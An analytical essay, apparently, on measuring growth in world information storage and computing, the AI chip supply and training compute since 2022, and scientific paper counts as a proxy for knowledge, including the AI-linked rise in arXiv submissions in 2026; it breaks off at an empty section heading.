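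| Two-way telecommunication | 0.28 exabytes a year | 65 exabytes a year | 28% | 34 months | 180 times |
| Storage | 2.6 exabytes | 295 exabytes | 23% | 40 months | 77 times |
| Broadcasting | 432 exabytes a year | 1,900 exabytes a year | 6% | 12 years | 3.4 times |

World totals grew slightly faster than capacity per person because population also grew. Total computing capacity grew 61% a year and storage 25%. At one instruction per stored byte, the world's general-purpose computers would have needed 2.4 hours to process everything in storage in 1986 and 46 seconds in 2007. Storage also grew faster than communication. The world's traffic would have filled all available storage in about two days in 1986 and almost eight weeks in 2007.

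The 58% for computing depends on which machines are counted. It covers machines whose users decide what they do, such as personal computers, servers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. Pocket calculators supplied 41% of this capacity in 1986. The capacity of chips with a fixed task grew by 83% a year per person. By 2007 nearly all of it was in graphics processors, from which today's AI chips descend, and general-purpose machines held only 3% of the computing capacity in the inventory. The combined capacity of the two groups grew by about 81% a year in total, rather than per person. Hilbert and López describe their count of fixed-task chips as an incomplete sample, so the 81% is less certain than the 58%.

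The computing total is also hard to reconcile with price data. Nordhaus's rates imply that a dollar bought more than a million times as much computing in 2006 as in 1985. Over a period of the same length, the capacity of general-purpose computers rose only about 21,000-fold. Together, these figures would mean that the world cut its spending on computers by a factor of about 60, which is plainly wrong. Part of the gap may come from the units, since Nordhaus timed later machines on whole programs while Hilbert and López counted instructions. Dividing one series by the other therefore cannot show how much of the growth came from investment. The inventory has no spending figures of its own either, so it cannot show whether the growth in capacity fed itself.

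### What four dates can show about the curve

Statistics on compression were so scarce that Hilbert and López estimated storage and communication for only four years: 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Four dates give three growth rates, which they consider the minimum needed for a basic idea of a curve's shape. In the table below, the rates for computing come from world totals and the others are per person.

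| Capacity | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6% | 23% | 60% |
| Storage | 27% | 18% | 26% |
| Broadcasting | 5.7% | 5.6% | 6.1% |

Hilbert and López conclude that these capacities are growing at "clearly exponential rates". If exponential means growth at a constant percentage rate, the description fits broadcasting, the slowest-growing of the four, much better than the other three.

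Given the likely errors in the estimates, storage might also have grown at a constant rate. A constant rate would put it at 12.6 exabytes in 1993 and 60.9 in 2000, compared with estimates of 15.8 and 54.5. These differences of 25% and 11% are smaller than the gap between two inventories for 2007. Hilbert and López counted 363 exabytes of digital storage hardware, before adjusting for compression, while the market research firm IDC counted 264.

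Errors of that size cannot explain the acceleration in telecommunication. At a constant growth rate, traffic in 2000 would have been 10.6 exabytes, nearly five times the estimate of 2.2. But three rising growth rates are compatible with a hyperbola, two exponentials joined when broadband arrived, or the early part of an S-curve.

Estimating computing capacity requires no compression data, so there is an estimate for every year. Hilbert and López divide each year's capacity by the sum of all earlier years' capacities since 1977. If capacity grows at a constant rate g, that sum tends towards the current capacity divided by g, so the ratio settles at g. The ratio stayed near 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and then fell to about 60%. In research notes on the world's computing, Naik (2014) wonders whether the dot-com boom and the spread of computer ownership explain the peak.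 If so, outside investment caused at least part of the acceleration. Hilbert and López filled gaps in their data with linear or exponential interpolation, so the yearly series is smoother than the underlying data.

### The change from analog to digital storage

In 1986 most stored information was on analog videotape, and digital devices held 0.8% of the total. Their share rose to 25% in 2000 and 94% in 2007. Applying these shares to each year's total shows that the amounts of analog and digital storage changed very differently.

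| Storage, in exabytes | 1986 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | 2.6 | 41 | 19 |
| Digital | 0.02 | 14 | 276 |

Storage as a whole grew by 23% a year, but this figure combines two different trends. Digital storage grew by about 59% a year until 2000 and 54% a year afterwards, which is close to exponential. Analog storage grew by 22% a year and then shrank by 10% a year.

Separating digital from analog storage also narrows the gap between storage and computing. Digital storage grew by 57% a year over the whole period and general-purpose computing by 61%, whereas the published rates, which include analog storage, suggest that computing grew more than twice as fast as storage. Hilbert and López attribute the lower rate for storage to its large analog base. Computing had no such base because the inventory leaves out the clerks and mechanical calculators that came before electronic machines.

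By 2007 analog storage was too small a share to slow the growth of the total. Total storage could therefore be expected to grow about 50% a year from then on, twice its earlier rate, even if digital storage grew no faster than before. In telecommunication the same shift was already complete. Fixed-line voice traffic grew only about 3.5-fold in 21 years, while Internet traffic went from almost nothing to 97% of the total. With so little of the total still voice, total traffic could grow much faster than 60% a year only if Internet traffic itself accelerated.

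### Later estimates

*Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017) extends the storage series to 2014, using the same kind of unit. It estimates 4.6 zettabytes for 2014, compared with a revised 309 exabytes for 2007. That growth of 47% a year is close to what the digital trend would predict, but it is weak confirmation because Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* describes the update as an extrapolation from the years up to 2007. The update also draws on IDC's figures.

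Hard disk sales offer a rough check on the 2014 figure of 4.6 zettabytes. StorageNewsletter's *It Never Happens Before* reports that makers shipped disks holding 142 exabytes in the third quarter of 2014, and that storage shipments had grown by about 40% a year for decades. At those rates, all the hard disks ever sold would hold about 2 zettabytes. Tapes, optical discs and memory chips would have to hold more than that to bring the total to 4.6, whereas in 2007 hard disks held just over half of the total. The 2014 figure is probably too high, though by less than a factor of about two.

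The best-known figures on world data come from IDC's "digital universe" reports, which the data-storage company EMC sponsored. IDC's estimate of 281 exabytes for 2007 is close to Hilbert and López's 295, but Hilbert (2015) points out in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* that IDC's figure includes data that people created or sent without necessarily keeping it, and that it isn't adjusted for compression. IDC's 2008 report relied partly on internal databases and gave one page of notes on its method, whereas Hilbert and López published more than 300 pages on theirs.

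Forecasts of data volume need even more caution. The World Economic Forum's *Are we running out of data storage space?* (2015) repeats an IDC forecast that 4.4 zettabytes in 2013 would become 44 by 2020, a rise of 39% a year. TechRadar's *World could 'run out of storage capacity' within two years warns Seagate* reports Seagate's warning that by 2016 the world would produce more data than it could easily store, with a shortfall of over six zettabytes by 2020. Seagate makes hard disks, so it gains if customers expect a shortage. But quarterly hard-disk shipments fell from 142 exabytes to 122 by mid-2015, and the growth of solid-state drives was far too small to make up the difference.

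### Stored bytes and knowledge

Hilbert and López's inventory measures storage capacity, counting an empty disk the same as a full one, and they had no reliable statistics on how much of that capacity was full. Growth in storage therefore does not by itself show that knowledge grew, though it is sometimes read that way.

Hilbert and López also count every copy. Their adjustment removes repetition within a file but not between files, so a song on a million phones counts a million times. The effect can be large, as it is for television. A team at Berkeley led by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian estimated that the world's stations made 69 petabytes (0.069 exabytes) of original programmes in 2002. Hilbert and López estimate that television sets displayed 1,113,000 petabytes in 2000, about 16,000 times as much. They describe counting only unique information by putting everything on one giant disk and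 compressing it together, but they present this as a thought experiment that nobody can carry out.

Even unique bytes differ greatly in value. By Hilbert and López's figures, a minute of television holds as much information as 8 to 19 million written words, because specifying every detail of the picture would take that much text. A mathematical proof of 5,000 words comes to about 34,000 bits, which a digital television receives in a sixtieth of a second. Storage statistics therefore mostly measure video and other bulky content. Paper's share of stored information fell from 0.33% in 1986 to 0.007% in 2007, although the amount stored on paper more than doubled.

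The amount of information people consume has grown much more slowly than the amount they can store. Roger Bohn and James Short, whose work Hilbert reviews, found that between 1980 and 2008 the information Americans consumed grew 5.4% a year measured in bytes and 2.6% a year measured in hours.

Hilbert and López measure the quantity of information and do not claim to measure knowledge. They count copies because they assume that anyone who keeps a copy has some use for it. They also argue that the value of information only makes sense as value per bit, so the bits have to be counted first. Because their inventory does not measure that value, people who want to measure knowledge usually count something else, such as scientific papers.

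## The supply of AI chips since 2022

Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's computing capacity ends in 2007. Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales begins in 2022 and covers far fewer kinds of machine, but it includes quarterly estimates and prices, so it can show how much of the growth in capacity came from spending.

### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Most companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates the numbers. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by that model's estimated average price. It then converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the rated 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100.

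In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that revenue corresponds to 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the quarter added roughly 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents. An A100, the model before the H100, counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, and an H20, a heavily downgraded version for China, counts as 0.15.

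The method differs for other companies. For Google's TPU chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that oversees their production. It then divides this amount by a price per chip, calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin, to get the number of chips. The figures for Amazon come mainly from what Amazon has disclosed, and those for Huawei from outside analysts.

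Prices are a major source of uncertainty. Press and analyst reports put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some of them quote the price of a whole server. Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total in H100-equivalents is only about 7% below Huang's, but it has too many old chips and too few new ones, so it may slightly understate growth.

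Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, which can be some time before anyone switches them on. It does not subtract worn-out chips, an omission it considers negligible because the total grows much faster than chips wear out. By January 2026 the total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents. Running them all would take more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

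### Why the reported growth rate fell

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That quarterly addition had grown by a factor of about 6 in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

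The drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes largely from the choice of period rather than from a slowdown during 2026. The January figure is an average that includes the surge of 2023, and growth had already slowed in the data behind it. Only Nvidia's series goes back to the start of 2022. Nvidia's third-quarter sales, in H100-equivalents, grew year over year by a factor of 4.6 in 2023, 2.4 in 2024 and 2.9 in 2025.

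The two reports also describe different quantities. In January, Epoch AI fitted its trend to the chips sold in each quarter, which is a flow, but announced the result as growth in total capacity, which is a stock. When growth in the flow slows, the stock keeps growing faster than the flow for several years. In the example below, additions grow by a factor of 6 a year up to year 0 and 2.5 a year after that.

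| Year | Added in the year | Growth of additions | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 times | 120 | 6.0 times |
| 1 | 250 | 2.5 times | 370 | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 625 | 2.5 times | 995 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 1,563 | 2.5 times | 2,558 | 2.6 times |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The stock's annual growth factor can therefore fall from 3 to 2.6 without any further slowdown in sales.

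Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

Figures for a single quarter are a poor guide to annual growth because sales jump when a new chip arrives. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Steady growth by a factor of 2.5 a year would have added only 26% in a quarter. But TPU sales in the third quarter of 2025 were about 800,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's January data, so they grew by a factor of about 2.5 over the full year.

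The growth rate of the AI chip supply fell after 2023, so the supply has not grown exponentially at a single rate since 2022. The data after 2023 are compatible with exponential growth at the lower rate and show no sign of superexponential growth.

### How much of the growth came from spending

Dividing the growth in added capacity by the improvement in price-performance gives the growth in spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in price-performance at a factor of 1.49. With added capacity growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending on AI chips would have grown by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, the growth in spending is slightly more than half of the growth in capacity.

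However, the capacity figure covers growth since 2024, while the price series starts in 2023 and so includes the nearly flat stretch before Blackwell. Price-performance may therefore have improved by more than 49% a year since 2024, in which case spending grew by less than 68%.

In Epoch AI's January data, the capacity sold rose by a factor of 2.9 between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Spending rose by a factor of 1.8 over the same period, from about $29 billion to $51 billion, so price-performance improved by a factor of 1.6. Spending again contributed slightly more than half of the growth in capacity. It contributed much more during the surge of 2023, when capacity sold rose by a factor of 5.9 and spending by a factor of 4.5 between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. Capacity later grew more slowly because spending did, although faster improvement in price-performance partly offset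 this.

### Whether earnings from AI pay for the chips

The supply of chips reinforces itself to the extent that earnings from AI services, and not outside money, pay for more chips.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This is growth of 50% to 60% a year, close to the estimate for chip spending. These figures do not show where the money came from. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon made large profits from other businesses before the AI boom, and they can spend those profits on chips.

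Buyers spent about $51 billion on AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of roughly $200 billion a year. For revenue from AI services to cover these purchases, it would have had to exceed all other costs, including electricity, buildings and staff, by $200 billion a year. That surplus would then have to grow by nearly 70% a year to keep computing capacity growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

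The leading AI developers were spending far less than this on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grows about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's growth rate implies that it was spending about $10 billion a year in late 2025, a twentieth of what the world was spending on chips. Some of that money came from investors instead of customers, so even this spending was only partly feedback.

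The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing, but their share is rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI inferred this from the power use that OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres, assuming that each year's new power runs the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year.

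There is better evidence that there would be customers for additional chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This supports the first half of the loop, in which more chips lead to more sales. It does not show that the sales are profitable enough to pay for the next chips, because a company can have more customers than it can serve and still lose money on each one.

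On this evidence, the financial feedback is real and probably getting stronger, but outside investment paid for most of the growth up to 2025. Because spending has risen so steeply since 2022, nobody has observed how much growth the feedback could sustain without that investment.

### Why training runs cannot keep outgrowing the chip supply

The computing used to train the leading language models has grown even faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that it has increased by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and growing about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, better chips and longer training runs. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year.

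If the computation used by the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5 a year and chip supply grows by 2.5, the fraction of the world's capacity that those runs need doubles every year. Their share of chip spending also roughly doubles, because their cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, about twice the factor for chip spending. Developers can continue this for a while by taking chips from other uses or by training for more months. But no training run can use more chips than exist, and a run that takes years delays the resulting model.

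The largest data centres give a rough idea of how long the gap could last. The first two rows of the table come from Epoch AI, whose data show that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The capacity of Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The world total for 2024 is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales up to September 2024, and the total for 2026 assumes that it has grown 2.6-fold a year since September 2025.

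| Date | Largest AI data centre | Its capacity in H100-equivalents | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5 million |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, enlarged | 200,000 | |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | About 45 million |

The largest site's share of the world total rose from about 2% to about 3% in a little over two years. If a single training run used all of Colossus 2, and the largest run's share of the world's AI chips then doubled every year, that share would reach about half after four years and 100% in just under five. Epoch AI writes that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. That is arithmetically possible for training, but one model would have to use a very large part of the world's capacity. If today's largest runs use less than the whole of Colossus 2, it would take longer to reach the limit.

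Plans for new sites suggest that growth may slow well before then. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but if the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6 million by that date. Data centres of this size take about two years to build, so any larger site that opens by then should already be under construction.

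Epoch AI has also argued that longer lead times will slow the growth of the computing power used for training. Developers once needed only to rent a few chips. Later they had to order tens of thousands, and now they need new data centres and more chip factories. Investors also have reason to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the results of each step before paying for the next, so growth slows as the steps take longer.

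### Capacity to run agents

H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip does arithmetic. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. This difference matters for AI agents because an agent builds up a long record of the files it has read and the commands it has run, and the model uses this record for every new token it writes. Chips keep the processed record in memory as a cache. When records are long, the size and speed of the memory can limit how many agents the chips can run before arithmetic speed does.

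Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Inference means running a trained model. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200.

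Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The average unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore run about 77% more agents than a year earlier. Most of this gain came from Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of the 8-bit capacity.

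Growth at this pace is unlikely to last, as *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. Because the capacity added is growing more slowly than total capacity, growth in the total should slow. If additions over the next year are again 3.3 times as large, total capacity will grow by a factor of about 3.6. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller gain. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's VR200 has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, while the GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200.

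The index describes what the hardware could do under ideal conditions. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half of the predicted throughput. The index does not account for how well software uses the chips, so real capacity may have grown by a factor larger or smaller than 4.6, depending on how software for the old and new chips improved.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures real systems instead. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test based on recordings of AI agents fixing problems in public software projects. The test replays these sessions on a hardware system, gradually increasing the number of simulated agents running at once, and includes pauses for the time agents spend waiting for other programs. It reports total throughput per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of rental cost, and the speed each agent gets.

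An earlier version of the test counted how many agents a system could run per megawatt while meeting a minimum speed. NVIDIA reported that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Li's index implies a gain of only about four times per megawatt, because a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on the index but uses about twice as much power by Epoch AI's ratings.

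The workloads differ, since the recorded sessions average about 27,000 tokens of input, a tenth of the length the index assumes. The minimum speed can also inflate the ratio, because an old system that can barely reach it can serve very few agents, and a slightly higher minimum would reduce that number to zero. NVIDIA sells the hardware and chose which result to advertise, so "up to 20 times" is better read as the most favourable case than as a typical gain.

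Both measures describe infrastructure. The index assumes a fixed workload and gives the same result whether or not the agents complete their tasks. The benchmark replays work that agents have already done, so faster hardware finishes the same sessions sooner without solving any additional problems. A chip that can run eight times as many agents does not enable any of them to complete a longer task. A more capable model might complete longer tasks on the same chips, but it could also need more computing per agent, so the world's chips would run fewer agents.

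## The number of scientific papers as a measure of knowledge

People who want to measure the growth of knowledge usually count scientific papers, because the record goes back to 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared in Paris and London. But the count also depends on how researchers choose to publish and, since late 2025, on how easily AI can write papers.

### Price's exponential and its expected end

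The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price began the statistical study of this record. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961) he counted the scientific journals founded up to each date. The number rose tenfold every fifty years, from about ten in 1750 to about 10,000 in 1900, which is 4.7% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. Price included journals that had since closed, so his total could never fall. He also found, from papers and their references, that science doubled every 10 to 15 years (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014, *Growth rates of modern science*).

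Price attributed the curve to feedback, with science growing in proportion to its current size. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the growth equation. But the number of scientists was also rising exponentially, and that alone could have produced the same curve.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price argued that the growth had to level off. Another hundredfold increase would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He expected growth to follow an S-curve and thought science had probably passed the midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s. On a logistic curve the midpoint is half the ceiling, so science could at most double from there, unless some change in its organisation started a new curve.

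### Growth rates since the seventeenth century

Bornmann and Mutz measured growth in two ways. They first counted the papers from each year between 1980 and 2012 that are listed in the Web of Science, a selective database of journals. The annual counts, which total 38.5 million papers, fit exponential growth of 2.96% a year, doubling about every 24 years.

To look further back, Bornmann and Mutz counted how many of the 756 million references in those papers pointed to works from each year since 1650. These counts grew by 0.45% a year until about 1750, by 2.35% until the 1920s and by 8.13% until about 2000. The rate more than tripled twice, which looks like superexponential growth, but Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge that this method overstates growth. Researchers cite recent work more than old work, so the counts would rise towards the present even if the number of papers published each year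 had never changed.

In a second study, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) avoided the problem by counting the papers themselves in Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions. They analysed the cumulative number of papers and treated the four databases as measurements of the same process. Over the whole record, this number grew by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. They then used a model in which the growth rate could change at dates estimated from the data.

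| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to about 1810 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| About 1810 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

A single exponential does not fit the record. It scores 2,019, compared with −550 for a model with the four periods in the table, on a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. Adding a fifth period for the Second World War barely improves the score. The growth rate rose, fell and rose again, so the record does not show steady acceleration either.

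A single logistic curve fits all papers even worse, with a score of 2,206. In the physical and technical sciences, it fits slightly better than a single exponential but far worse than a model with separate periods. Price's forecast of the midpoint was wrong for the literature. At 5.08% a year, the stock of papers grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018, whereas a logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. He may still be right that a ceiling exists, because an S-curve looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling.

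The rates for the early periods are less certain than the close fit suggests. A cumulative total is easier to fit closely than yearly output because it grows more smoothly. Only Dimensions reaches back to the seventeenth century, and Bornmann and colleagues filled the gaps in the other databases with statistical estimates. Microsoft Academic starts in 1800, and a cumulative total that starts from zero grows quickly at first even if yearly output is constant. This may explain part of the jump around 1810. In the technical sciences, the model gives growth of 22.78% a year between 1793 and 1810, which Bornmann and colleagues cannot explain.

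For recent decades, the two studies differ by about two percentage points a year. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the difference between their 4.10% and the earlier 2.96% to the longer period, but they also used broader databases and measured the cumulative stock of papers instead of the annual flow. A reasonable range for the decades before AI is 3% to 5% a year, far below the growth rate of computing.

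### The claim that knowledge doubles every 12 hours

Talks and articles also cite much faster growth. They usually claim that human knowledge doubled every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, that it now doubles every 13 months, and that it will soon double every 12 hours. Writers credit the early figures to the designer Buckminster Fuller and his book *Critical Path* (1981), and the 12-hour figure to IBM. A widely copied 2013 article by David Russell Schilling on the website Industry Tap gives the 13-month figure without explaining what was counted.

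The IBM figure probably comes from *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a white paper on the cost of storing business data. It projected that within four years the world's "information base" would double every 11 hours. Later writers turned this forecast about stored data into one about knowledge. The forecast was badly wrong even for data, since digital storage was doubling about every 18 months.

Doubling every 11 hours could not last. If the 295 exabytes of stored data that Hilbert and López estimated for 2007 doubled at that rate, the number of stored bits would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, within three months.

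The early figures also conflict with the record of papers. If the number of papers measures knowledge, then knowledge doubled every 13 to 25 years before 1900, not every century. The supposed acceleration comes from joining a vague estimate of knowledge to a forecast of data storage.

### What one paper is worth

Even an accurate count of papers is a poor measure of knowledge unless the average paper keeps the same value. Researchers can divide one result among several papers, a practice known as salami slicing, and they have reason to do so when employers and funders count publications. Publishing habits also differ between fields and have changed over the centuries. Bornmann and Mutz warn that an increase in the number of papers may not mean an equal increase in usable knowledge.

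Changes in a database's coverage can also look like growth in science. Bornmann and Mutz cite work by Carolin Michels and Ulrich Schmoch on the Web of Science, where the number of articles rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008. The growth of science accounted for 17 percentage points of that increase, and the rest came from the database adding journals it had previously left out. Excluding those journals lowers the growth rate over the eight years from 3.7% to 2.0% a year.

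The growth in papers does not show that existing knowledge made researchers faster. Bornmann and colleagues discuss a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, which followed more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. More recent scientists put their names on more papers, but they also had more co-authors on each one. Adjusted for co-authorship, output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly declined. The growth in papers therefore came mainly from an increase in the number of scientists. That increase is an outside input, rather than a result of existing knowledge, to the extent that governments and companies pay for scientists for other reasons.

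The information scientist Staša Milojević tried to measure ideas more directly. In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), she analysed the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, some of them 130 years old. She counted the distinct phrases in samples with a fixed number of articles, because a larger sample contains more distinct phrases even if the field has no new ideas. She found that periods when the range of concepts widened often did not coincide with periods when the number of papers grew. Santo Fortunato and colleagues, reviewing this work in *Science of science* (2018), concluded that the literature grows exponentially while the range of ideas grows only linearly.

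If this conclusion is right, the number of papers needed for each new concept has been rising exponentially. But phrases are also an imperfect unit, because a new name for an old idea counts as a new concept and a minor technique counts as much as a major theory. A sample of fixed size also measures how varied science is at a given time, and the total number of concepts in all papers could grow faster than that variety.

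### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked at what happens to older work once a new paper appears. If later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the papers it built on, it has disrupted its field. If they cite both, it has consolidated what was already there. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023) applies an index based on this idea to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents:

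CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The main results use citations from the first five years after publication. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

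Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The average fell because the number of other papers grew while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. A constant number of highly disruptive papers per year would make their total grow linearly, as Milojević's work suggests the number of concepts does.

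*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Vincent Holst and colleagues, argues that missing data drives the measured decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries were common among older papers and became rarer. Suppose they fall from 40% of the database to 5%, while all other papers keep an average score of 0.02. The overall average then drops from 0.41 to 0.07 with no change in science. Holst and colleagues found that most of these papers did contain references, which were missing from the database. A plotting error had kept these entries out of the published charts of the scores, although they remained in the analysis.

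Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after they remove the entries without references. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out separately that longer reference lists push the index towards zero, because later papers are more likely to cite at least one item on them. Some decline may be real, but the near-total fall in the original figures is not reliable evidence that science has stopped producing new directions.

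### The surge in submissions since late 2025

AI has since provided a sharper test of papers as a measure, because within a few months it changed how much work it takes to write them. The best record is from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers, mostly before peer review. The September figures below come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), except the 2025 figure, which comes from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*.

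| September | Submissions | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

These figures are flows (new papers per period), and single months exaggerate the change. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions for January to September rose by 30% between 2025 and 2026. His method was to fit an exponential with seasonal variation and search for dates when the growth rate changed. Contaldi, a physicist, had an AI agent collect the data, run the analysis and write the first draft of the paper.

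Contaldi found two changes in the trend of submissions after the pandemic. The first, in mid-2022, preceded ChatGPT's release and reflected a boom in AI research. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing by about 8% a year until November 2025, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect there. The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released models that could work by themselves for long periods. Submissions outside computer science have since been 17% above their earlier trend.

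The increase was largest in mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects, averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July.

The timing suggests that AI agents caused the surge, and a comparison within particle physics supports this. Theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding, but theorists can complete a project by reasoning and writing, while experimenters need data from large machines. Yearly growth in theoretical papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. But Contaldi found no clear difference between the two groups in how far they departed from the earlier trend.

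A survey found that in February 2026 mathematicians used a popular AI coding agent at the lowest rate and economists and social scientists at the highest, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Contaldi suggests that the effect depends more on how much of a field's research is formal reasoning and writing. Mathematicians may also have adopted agents after the survey, since growth in their submissions accelerated sharply only from March.

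Counting papers by the wrong date can produce a false surge. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for theoretical particle physics and found 1,192 papers for December 2025, compared with 780 a year earlier. The search used the date of each paper's latest revision, so recently revised older papers inflated the counts for recent months. By original submission date, the numbers were 855 and 815, respectively.

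### The cap and the acknowledgements

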